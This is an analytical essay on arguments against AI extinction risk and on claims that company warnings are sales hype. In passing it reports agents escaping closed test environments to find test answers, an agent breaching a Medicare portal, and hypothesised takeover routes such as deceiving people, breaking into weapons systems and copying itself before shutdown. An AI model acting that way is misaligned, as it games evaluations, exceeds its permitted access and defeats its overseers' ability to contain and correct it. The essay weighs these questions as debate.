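Pinker has predicted less accurately than Alexander how far language models would improve. Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that in their 2022 exchanges Pinker and Marcus were more struck by GPT-3's blunders, such as failing to add one trophy to two, while he and Alexander were more struck by its abilities. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, and they did. In 2023, when models still had trouble working out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, Pinker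 wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". He has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become, and that he did not expect companies to release them so recklessly. This record is a reason to discount his intuitions about the next model, but it is weaker evidence about whether a much more capable model would take over.

On 23 November, Pinker (2026) returned to the argument in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with the bleaker ending of "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In it, an AI fills the prairies and icecaps with factories, decides that people are in the way, infects nearly everyone with engineered diseases and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker sets this beside Alexander's stated odds of human extinction, between one in five and one in three, and remarks that 2027, the authors' most likely year, was about six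 weeks away. This is a little unfair, because the killing happens in mid-2030 in the passage he quotes. He has better grounds for treating the story as a serious forecast. A story with that many steps is unlikely to come true in detail, but Alexander's odds cover every route to extinction, so showing that one route is far-fetched lowers them only a little.

### The wrong kind of machine

LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually, but not through language models. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of a text, and he thinks text contains too little of what a child learns from watching and handling things. In his view, a machine needs a "world model" that lets it predict the results of its actions and plan with those predictions. He left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to found a company that develops such systems, and in 2026 he still holds that language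 models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He has also openly criticized people who warn about AI's dangers. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* mentions an attack he made on Amodei while at Meta.

In talks from 2023 LeCun gave a mathematical reason for doubting that language models could do long tasks. Suppose a model produces its answer one word at a time, and each word has a small probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course. The chance that an answer of *n* words stays on course is then

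P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting each word wrong, a 1,000-word answer comes out right about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-word answer almost never does. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and permanent. Newer models often notice and fix their mistakes, and longer reasoning now tends to improve their answers to hard questions.

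One of LeCun's best-known predictions failed for a similar reason. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if you push a table, an object on it moves too, and that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn it. Within about a year, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. His broader point has held up better, since robots that do housework in an unfamiliar home remain far behind chatbots that write software.

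Marcus argues that language models imitate patterns in their training data without forming reliable models of what the words refer to. He has long argued for combining them with older methods that follow explicit rules. He published his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and progress since then does not seem to have stalled. But he correctly predicted that larger models would continue to state invented facts with confidence.

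He deserves credit for making some of his doubts testable. In May 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that by 2029 AI would fail at least three of five tasks:

- follow a film and explain what is going on in it
- answer questions about a novel reliably
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn any mathematical proof in the literature into a form that a computer can check

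Musk did not take the bet. AI now looks much more likely to complete the coding and mathematics tasks than it did when Marcus proposed the bet, and the cooking task is probably the one it is least likely to complete.

Even if LeCun and Marcus are completely right about language models, their argument is more about when and how superintelligence will arrive than about whether it would be dangerous. Marcus says that superintelligence will "presumably" come eventually. A language model could also bring it closer without becoming superintelligent itself. If a model can do much of an AI researcher's work, it could help find the missing design that LeCun is looking for, and the wait could be short. Recursive self-improvement therefore matters a great deal to this objection, which gives people time only if current systems cannot help find the missing ideas.

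### Whether a language model can want anything

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a journey time but cannot drive the car. Steering requires feedback, memory, persistent goals and a means of acting on the world. If the definition of intelligence includes steering, every highly intelligent system is dangerous by definition, but nobody has shown that any real one would be.

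Brown's *Screaming in a windowless van* reports a more technical version of this doubt from an AI practitioner, who thinks the industry formed its fears before 2016, when the leading method was reinforcement learning. In that method, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually comes to prefer the actions that raise it. Such a program "wants" the reward in a fairly literal sense, and the paperclip story describes what happens when the reward leaves something out. But the method worked only in small, closed worlds such as Go and simple video games, because larger worlds contain too many possible situations for trial and error. Language models work in the larger world, and they learned to do so by predicting text rather than by pursuing a reward.

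This described the field well for several years, but developers have since combined the two methods. They first train a model on text, which gives it broad knowledge, and then use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming. They also build the model into an agent that can run programs, keep notes, read error messages and continue until the task is done. Such an agent has feedback, memory, a means of acting and a goal that lasts at least as long as the task.

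People who fear misalignment also don't need to settle whether the agent really wants anything. A chess program has no feelings about its queen, but its opponent should still expect it to defend the piece. Bensinger and colleagues accordingly make a claim about how a superintelligence would act, which is that it would very likely exhibit "goal-oriented behavior". If a system reliably gets around obstacles to some result, people in its way are in danger regardless of what is happening inside it.

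Sceptics can answer that a chess program never tries to stop anyone switching it off, because the off switch is not part of the game. This is true of chess programs, but an agent that works on computers may be able to find and change the program that monitors it. According to Mounk, agents in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 got out of a closed test environment and looked for solutions to the problems in their test. The environment failed to contain them, whether or not they had desires.

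Still, the catastrophic scenarios also assume that an agent has a goal that outlasts its task, applies without limit and survives retraining. Breaking out of a test to get a better score shows that an agent can pursue a short-lived goal by unwelcome means. It does not show that the agent has long-term goals, and sceptics are still right to ask for evidence of those.

### AI as a normal technology

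*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) presents the most developed alternative to the idea of a sudden superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they expect people and institutions to determine how quickly it changes the world, and they expect this to take decades. They still consider AI important, and compare it to technologies such as electricity and the internet.

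"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes four stages that people often conflate. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations eventually reorganise their work around them. The last stage is usually the slowest. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned the whole factory floor around electric power. Adoption is even slower in dangerous or tightly regulated work, because failures make people cautious. One of the paper's examples is a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

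Slow adoption would give people time to build controls, and Narayanan and Kapoor think many of these already exist in other industries, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-outs, and the computer security rule that a program should have only the access its job requires. They also think slow adoption answers the paperclip story, because a company would let an AI run something important only after it had done well in less important jobs, and an AI that took its instructions too literally would fail in those. They would put many of the defences against misuse outside the model. An email filter, for example, can catch a fraudulent message whether or not an AI wrote it.

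The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) similarly argues that the 2026 cases of "rogue" AI came from poor oversight and engineering, which known security practices can fix, and that AI-assisted hackers used familiar techniques, only faster or with more skill. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* notes that governments learned to regulate railways, aviation and nuclear energy, and suggests that doom scenarios sound more plausible with "save humanity" in place of "destroy humanity". AI might, for example, design vaccines or help deflect an asteroid. That may well be true, but a technology can do great good and still carry a serious risk, as nuclear energy did.

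The weakness in the argument from slow adoption is that the most worrying use of AI does not depend on the rest of the economy. Hospitals and factories may take twenty years to reorganise, but an AI company can give its newest model to its own researchers the day it finishes training. If the danger comes from AI systems speeding up AI research, it could grow inside a few companies before most workplaces have adopted AI. The Hugging Face break-in also happened during testing, before any customer had adopted the agents involved. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that research has bottlenecks too, and that developers learn much of what they need to know only when people use their products. The two sides probably differ most on how much these bottlenecks slow research.

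Competition could also weaken the controls, as Bengio and colleagues warn. Known practices would have prevented the recent incidents, but that is only partly comforting, because some of the best-funded AI developers in the world knew those practices and the incidents still happened.

### Checkpoints and human failings

Some sceptics grant that a dangerous superintelligence is possible and rely on people to stop it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this argument from interviews and opinion pieces. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, though the paper states the opposing arguments carefully. In their version, humanity would have to pass several checkpoints before it was in serious danger:

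- People choose to build a superintelligence.
- They give up control of the resources it needs, such as electricity and chips.
- They automate the whole economy, so that it no longer needs human workers.
- They give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
- They fail to shut it down once it becomes a threat.

People could intervene at each of these points. Pinker made the first intervention famous in *Enlightenment Now*, where his advice about an all-powerful, tamper-proof doomsday computer was "don't build one". The neuroscientist Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve people, because it would depend on them as people depend on plants for oxygen. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether humans wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk from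 AI, though mainly from misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints offer little protection. They argue that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, deceive people into helping it, break into weapons systems without being granted access, and copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to switch it off. They may be right, but they assume that superior intelligence readily brings money, access and influence, which Pinker disputes. Readers who agree with him will think the checkpoints offer much more protection.

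They have more hope for the first checkpoint, deciding not to build a dangerous system, but it works only if people can recognise the danger in advance and agree to stop. Models have gained abilities that their makers did not predict, and the makers still understand little of how the models work inside. Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 open letter asked for. The record since then is slightly better. In autumn 2026, as the Korea Times noted, OpenAI withheld its latest model over safety concerns, and the heads of the leading companies agreed to voluntary controls and outside audits. But withholding one finished model from the public is much easier than not building its successor while competitors carry on.

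A related argument is that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings: developers who are careless, users who trust it too much or mean harm, and regulators who lack foresight. On this view, society already has good reasons to deal with those failings. Doing so will also reduce any existential risk, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios of machine takeover.

Korman (2026) argues in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal shows that the real danger is mundane, and that AI companies make it worse by their preoccupation with a coming "machine god". In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport blames the events of 2026 on reckless experiments by companies pursuing superintelligence, which he does not believe in, and wants someone to intervene. Both critics agree with people who fear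 extinction that the companies should behave better, and disagree with them mainly about why.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that reducing human failings would remove many serious risks, but they think the argument for doing this instead of studying takeover scenarios is either inadequate or empty. Several research groups might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when others combine their results. If a defender replies that combining them was careless, then every technological disaster counts as a human failing, and the advice amounts to "avoid mistakes". To make the advice useful, someone has to work out which mistakes would be fatal, and that means studying takeover scenarios. People may also be unable to overcome their failings well enough. Hinton and LeCun, for example, have spent their careers in the same field and hold wildly different views of the risk, so at least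 one of them is badly wrong.

### Marcus's position

Marcus belongs partly to both camps. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), published two days after Coxon's resignation, he tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. Still, he takes seriously Coxon's account of what his colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, and finds it terrifying that they believe it and keep working. But he doesn't think skill at building AI makes them experts on how the rest of the world works.

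Marcus objects that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over and nobody managed to unplug it, advocates of the extinction argument would still have to explain how it would kill everybody. He says he has never seen an advocate do this with any sophistication, and he thinks they underestimate humanity and know little about war. He calls *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best attempt so far but finds its extinction story weak.

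When the book came out, Marcus summed up his advice in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." He thinks AI already does harm and poses many real risks, including the concentration of power in a few companies, which he accuses the prophets of doom of having helped to enrich. In his view, machines are not trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon".

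The distinction between catastrophe and extinction is useful, though much of the public argument overlooks it. People live on every continent, some on remote islands or in submarines, and a disaster that killed nine in ten would leave about 800 million alive. But a machine could take permanent control without killing every survivor, so Marcus's objection is strong against the claim that everyone will die and much weaker against Benton's fear of permanent disempowerment. Lawfare's review of the same book leaves open whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity at all, how hard alignment is, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

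### What would count against each objection

None of these objections is beyond the reach of evidence, though some are easier to test than others.

- **Intelligence does not convert into power.** It would count against Pinker if an AI made advances in an experimental science with far fewer experiments than specialists need, or if an agent acquired money and human helpers that nobody had authorised. Higher scores on written tests would not, since he can accept those.
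- **Language models are the wrong kind of machine.** Success at three of Marcus's five tasks by 2029 would lose him the bet he offered. For LeCun, the telling case would be a system built mainly on a language model that plans and acts competently in unfamiliar physical surroundings. A language model that discovered a better design for AI would leave his theory intact and remove most of the comfort in it.
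- **Models have no goals of their own.** The observation to look for is an agent that keeps pursuing an aim from one task to the next after its operators have told it to stop, or one that works to keep its aim through retraining. It should happen in ordinary use. A test that hands the agent a goal and a reason to defend it shows much less.
- **AI will spread slowly enough to control.** Narayanan and Kapoor would be in trouble if companies or armies removed human approval from high-stakes decisions within a few years, or if AI research sped up sharply inside the laboratories while the rest of the economy barely changed. They have also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections.
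- **People will intervene in time.** This would look much weaker if a laboratory found clear signs that a model was dangerous, other experts agreed, and development went ahead anyway because a competitor was close behind. An agent that kept running somewhere after its operators had tried to shut it down would be worse.
- **The real danger is human failing.** A serious loss of control at a company that had followed every recognised security practice would be hard to explain as carelessness, unless "carelessness" covers whatever goes wrong.
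- **Humanity would survive an attack.** Nobody can test this directly. The nearest evidence would come from exercises on how well governments detect and contain an engineered disease, and poor results would weaken Marcus's case even if no AI had ever shown any wish to start one.

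## The charge that extinction warnings are commercial hype

Pinker, LeCun and the other sceptics argue mainly about what machines could do, but other critics focus on who issues the warnings. Several of the most prominent warnings come from companies that sell AI and need enormous sums to build it, and these critics think talk of extinction helps the companies sell AI and raise money. They call such talk "criti-hype", a term that predates ChatGPT.

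### How the word came to cover extinction warnings

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term in his 2021 online essay "You're Doing It Wrong". He defined it as criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype", as Richard Seymour quotes him in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). A seller exaggerates what a product can do, a critic believes the exaggeration and warns of terrible consequences, and the public ends up more impressed with the product.

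*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper about regulating AI that cannot do what its sellers claim, illustrates the practical harm with examples such as "emotion AI", software that supposedly detects people's feelings. If campaigners warn mainly that police will use it on crowds of protesters, lawmakers may ban that use and leave employers free to judge job applicants with it. The warning also implies that the software works. According to the paper, early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, until campaigners drew attention to harms that emotion AI was already causing.

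Vinsel's complaint was mostly about outsiders, such as academics and journalists. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* describes how he returned to it in 2024, criticising progressive academics for studying hyped technologies that few people use yet instead of the technologies that hurt people now. Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the word to fears about AI and said that people talk this way "when they're selling something". By September 2026 Seymour was applying the word to the posts by Coxon and Hubinger.

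The word's meaning has changed somewhat. Vinsel's typical critic believes the seller's claims without having tested them, whereas Coxon and Hubinger helped to build the product. They may be wrong about where it is heading, but they did not get their view from marketing.

### How a warning could help a company

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that people will let AI into every part of their lives only if they believe it is extremely good, and that nothing sounds more capable to customers than a machine that could end civilisation. He jokes that such a machine "can surely handle some work emails". Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to lead research on AI ethics at Google, made a similar complaint in March 2023. Responding to the open letter calling for a pause, she, Bender and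 two other colleagues said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed its sensible recommendations. That June, according to Swoboda and colleagues, Gebru questioned how much serious attention worries about extinction deserve.

Danger is an odd thing to advertise. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport compares the AI companies to Ford announcing that its F-150 trucks might burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this as long as less cautious carmakers exist. Newport wants to show how absurd the companies sound, but his example also weakens Serazio's argument, because nobody thinks Ford would sell more trucks this way. Serazio could answer that catching fire makes a truck worse, while an AI that could defeat humanity would have to be very capable. But most customers want a capable product that does what they tell it. Amodei himself said in 2025 that businesses want models they can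 easily control and understand (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). Serazio has also studied more than seventy AI commercials and reports themes such as empowerment and efficiency. In their paid advertising, the companies seem to prefer to show AI helping with everyday tasks, such as organising a book club.

Talk of extinction may work better on investors. Seymour thinks that insiders who talk about it mean that their work is "maximally important and demands unprecedented investment". He also describes the argument that conscientious developers need more money and faster progress because, if they stop, reckless ones will carry on. "The risk is the justification", he writes. He sees similar exaggeration in the industry's scientific claims. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises his example, OpenAI's announcement that its agents had solved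 the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. Seymour objected that OpenAI had built on results by two mathematicians and that its work had not been peer-reviewed.

The sums involved make this more plausible. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A company could not justify spending on that scale by selling a useful office program, but it might if investors believed that AI would soon do most human work. Investors also have less reason than customers to mind the danger, because shareholders would receive the profits if the technology succeeded, while everyone would suffer from a catastrophe.

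Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, is worried about regulatory capture, which means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published by Andreessen Horowitz in June 2023, draws on an economist's story about the American ban on alcohol. Baptists campaigned for the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted it because they made money selling illegal liquor. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are the people who sincerely spread the panic about AI, and the bootleggers are those who take advantage of it (SiliconANGLE, 2023). By bootleggers he meant chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors".

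Rules can have this effect because much of the cost of obeying them is the same for large and small companies. Suppose a licence requires $20 million of testing and legal work. That is about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which was $33.2 billion, but a start-up with revenue of $5 million could not afford it. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, however, so *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), a paper very critical of "corporate alarmism", says only that licensing and similar rules may favour the established laboratories, depending on how the rules are designed.

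Warnings can also make a company's staff the recognised experts on what society should do. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, complained in September 2026 about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The science writer Philip Ball quotes her in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. He describes interviewers reacting to industry figures with amazement while editors put critical voices in a "sceptics box". In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise an AI paradise and people who predict an AI apocalypse both present AI as all-powerful and inevitable. The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx, writing in Zeteo that September, warned against treating the industry as "the most trustworthy narrators" of the technology's future. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) sums up the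 companies' message to regulators as "you should be scared out of your mind, and only we can help you".

This is a reasonable complaint even if the experts are honest and correct. Building a language model doesn't teach someone much about labour markets, war or government. But a frightened government will still turn to the few people who have worked with the most capable systems, and nearly all of them work for the companies it wants to regulate. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a broader objection from Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, and Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. They argued throughout 2025 that the story of an imminent machine takeover hides how much economic and computing power a few companies already have.

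Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* adds that insiders who predict doom make the technology seem inevitable, because they shift the discussion from whether to build it to how. This criticism fits many executives well, but it fits Coxon less well because he was open to a temporary ban.

### Insincere warnings and convenient ones

Critics who call the warnings hype make two different accusations. Some say that the people issuing the warnings do not believe them. Others accept that the warnings are sincere but say that they still help the AI business.

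In June 2023, shortly after the executives signed the Statement on AI Risk, Whittaker told the *Guardian* that they could pause AI themselves if they wanted to, and she called their warnings disingenuous. Andreessen also accuses his bootleggers of insincerity. He finds the position of some Baptists so extreme and unscientific that he decides to "question their motives as well".

In Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, another investor objects that Andreessen psychoanalyses people who worry about AI and says very little about whether they are right. The objection is fair, since Andreessen offers little more on that question than the assertion that AI has no goals because it is not alive.

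Andreessen also has a large financial interest in AI. In *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* Guzman (2023) notes that AI is central to many of the start-ups he invests in. Marx pointed out in his newsletter Disconnect that Andreessen's firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency. Strict rules might help OpenAI against small competitors, but a lack of rules would help Andreessen's start-ups. If a financial interest were enough to dismiss what someone says about AI, readers would have to dismiss Andreessen too.

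Most of the critics who wrote in 2026 were more careful. Seymour says he does not doubt that people like Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. Serazio says their warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and that a statement can be "both alarmist and advertising". Defector's article mentions cynical marketing motives but allows that the insiders may believe what they say. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* argues that well-meaning academics and campaigners may also promote corporate interests without intending to.

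This milder accusation could be true even if a warning is sincere. Coxon gave up shares by leaving when he did, but his posts could still have made Anthropic sound impressive.

Whether a sincere warning helps the industry probably depends on the remedy proposed with it. A developer that calls itself careful benefits from "AI could kill us all, so fund the careful developers", but not from "AI could kill us all, so ban it", which is the conclusion Sanders has drawn. Critics of the industry could share the position Garrison Lovely takes in *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), published in Jacobin, as Seymour's article was. He treats AI's existential risks as real and says that managing them will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* similarly complains that the left has refused to engage seriously with AI and left the debate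 to the right.

The critics also disagree about which policies the warnings encourage. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that predictions of extreme futures reinforce calls for progress without regulation, while Andreessen expects the warnings to produce too much regulation. Both could be right about different countries or different years, but anyone who blames the warnings for either result needs to show how they led to it.

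### What the companies did about laws

If the warnings were a bid for protective regulation, the largest AI companies should have welcomed regulation when legislators proposed it. In May 2023 Altman told American senators that the government should license AI models above a certain level of capability, though he also said he opposed regulatory capture. The next year California's legislature passed SB 1047, which was milder than a licence. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow safety plans and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure.

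OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments and got several. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

This counts against Andreessen's theory, because most of the companies that were supposed to profit from regulation campaigned against the bill. The bill's cost threshold also exempted nearly all start-ups, although opponents argued that it would indirectly hurt those that build on large models released by companies such as Meta.

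OpenAI's conduct supports a different suspicion, that its warnings were empty. Its chief executive had asked for a strict federal system, which did not exist, and the company then fought a weaker state law that was close to becoming law. That could be hypocrisy, or a real preference for one national rule over fifty state ones. Critics need to decide in advance what they would expect from a sincere company, because if they treat support for a law as proof that a company wants to capture the regulator, and opposition as proof that its warnings were empty, no conduct could count in its favour.

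The companies continued to disagree over later laws. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with the heaviest duties falling on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, including Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the main backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict state laws on AI. It campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a similar safety bill. Brockman gave his own money, but the gift suggests that OpenAI's leadership was not united behind the kind of rules Altman had requested.

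The voluntary accord that the leading companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is much weaker evidence of their motives, because both a company that feared extinction and one that only wanted to look responsible would have signed it. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

### Pauses and promises

Whittaker objected in 2023 that the executives could stop if they really believed what they said. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

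A critic could take this as proof that the original promise was insincere. Anthropic could answer that stopping alone would only let a less careful company get ahead. That answer is consistent with its stated beliefs, but it can excuse almost anything, because in a close race a competitor is nearly always just behind.

On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei made a much stronger promise. He said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Anthropic probably could not keep this promise while following the February policy if a competitor were close behind.

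Ordinary shareholders could not force Anthropic to hurry. According to The Tech Portal, the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's bills may put more pressure on it. The company has committed to pay $69.8 billion within a year, about twice its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. But it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it can afford to wait for a while.

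OpenAI has stopped work more than once. In August 2026 it paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped a closed test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It stopped again for 11 days in September and resumed training on 1 October after tightening its security (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). At the end of September it also shelved the planned release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results in safety tests. By then Altman had signalled that OpenAI would not go ahead with its own share offering while safety risks were mounting (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*).

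These decisions cost money, since a shelved model earns nothing while competitors keep selling theirs. They are fairly good evidence that OpenAI worries about accidents with its current systems, but weaker evidence that it worries about extinction. The pause lasted only eleven days, and OpenAI used it to fix holes in its computer security. A company with no concern about superintelligence might have done the same after its software broke into somebody else's servers.

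Spending on safety research is another way to compare what a company says with what it does. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Bengio and colleagues had asked companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The two figures are not quite comparable, because computing power leaves out staff and a single week may be unusual. Still, 6% looks low given Hubinger's estimate of the danger.

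The companies' conduct shows that they give other aims, such as staying ahead of competitors, more weight than their warnings would suggest. It does not show that they are lying about what they believe, because people often behave this way about dangers they sincerely believe in. A smoker, for example, may know exactly what cigarettes do and carry on smoking.

### Whether the warnings bring in money

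No published study seems to measure whether extinction warnings raise an AI company's sales or investment. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* lists good publicity and more investment among the benefits of such warnings, but it gathers these claims from commentary and does not measure the effects. Critics mostly point out that companies attract money while issuing the warnings. *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026) says that companies like Anthropic regularly warn about AI "and then rake in tens of billions of dollars".

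*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up thirteenfold from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. But Anthropic's founders were already concerned about safety when they left OpenAI to start the company in 2021. If such concerns sold the product, it is strange that this growth took five years. The Los Angeles Times connects the growth to Claude Code, a programming tool released in 2025, which is a simpler explanation.

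The share offering looks at first like a better test, because Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Few companies, if any, have given investors such a warning. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in the public version, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They took up about 80 of 261 pages in an earlier version, compared with about 38 of 277 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business.

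However, Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before they go public. They have a legal reason to do so, since investors who lose money can sue over a serious risk that the company left out. Anthropic's prospectus is therefore poor evidence that the company uses warnings of extinction to sell shares. It is somewhat better evidence that Anthropic's leaders and lawyers consider the risk real enough to mention.

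Trevor Noren, an analyst at Sage Road Research, thought the disclosures might put people off. He told the Los Angeles Times that small investors who were paying attention had "every reason to question" whether the company could keep growing if its models misbehaved. But investors bought the shares at $83 each, above Anthropic's planned range of $70 to $78, and the offering raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares opened 34% above the offer price and were about 14% above it by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares promised to staff, less than the $2 trillion people had talked about in early October.

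The warnings evidently did not frighten investors away. Nobody knows whether they attracted any, or whether the shares would have sold for more without them. Moran also mentions that the warnings could hurt a company in court. A coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm, and a company that has publicly described that harm will find it harder to deny knowing about it.

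Researchers could test the sales theory fairly easily by showing the same AI product to two randomly chosen groups of business buyers, adding an extinction warning for one group, and asking both what they would pay. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, economists can also look at how the share price moves after a new warning, although many other things affect the price on any given day.

### How much an interested warning is worth

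If the critics are right that AI companies have a motive to exaggerate, readers should trust the companies' warnings less. To see how much less, suppose that 100 of 1,000 new technologies are dangerous, so any one of them has a 10% chance of being dangerous before anyone says anything about it. The table compares four kinds of witness, using invented numbers.

| Witness | Dangerous technologies that draw a warning (of 100) | Safe technologies that draw a warning (of 900) | Chance of danger after a warning |
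|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with nothing to gain | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Seller who tends to exaggerate | 95 | 540 | 15% |
| Seller who warns regardless of the facts | 95 | 855 | 10% |
| Seller who hides real dangers and invents false ones | 30 | 540 | 5% |

The expert issues 180 warnings, and half of them are correct. The exaggerating seller issues 635, of which 95 are correct, so a warning raises the chance of danger only from 10% to 15%. The motive to exaggerate removes most of the warning's value, but not all of it. If a seller warns equally often whether or not there is danger, the warning is worthless, but it leaves the chance at 10% and so gives no reason to feel safer.

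A warning is evidence of safety only if it is more likely when the product is safe than when it is dangerous. Tobacco companies denied for decades that cigarettes caused cancer, and an industry that hid its real dangers in this way while boasting about imaginary ones would fit the last row. Anyone who argues from the companies' motives to the conclusion that AI is safe has to show that AI companies behave like this. That would be hard to show for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both published accounts of break-ins by their own agents.

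The example also shows why it matters that some of the people who warn have little to gain. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Bengio is a university professor. Turing and Wiener issued their warnings before there was an AI industry. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) makes a similar reply to the charge that Musk talked about AI risk to increase sales, pointing out that he had given $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone accused him of this. The gift is decent evidence that he was worried, though he may also have enjoyed the publicity.

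If an expert with nothing to gain joins the exaggerating seller in warning of danger, the chance of danger in the example rises from 15% to about 61%. This assumes that the expert reached the conclusion independently, which is often doubtful in this debate. Many of the people who fear extinction have read the same books and learned the same arguments from one another, whether or not they have a financial stake. A hundred of their signatures are therefore stronger evidence than one, but much weaker evidence than a hundred independent conclusions would be.

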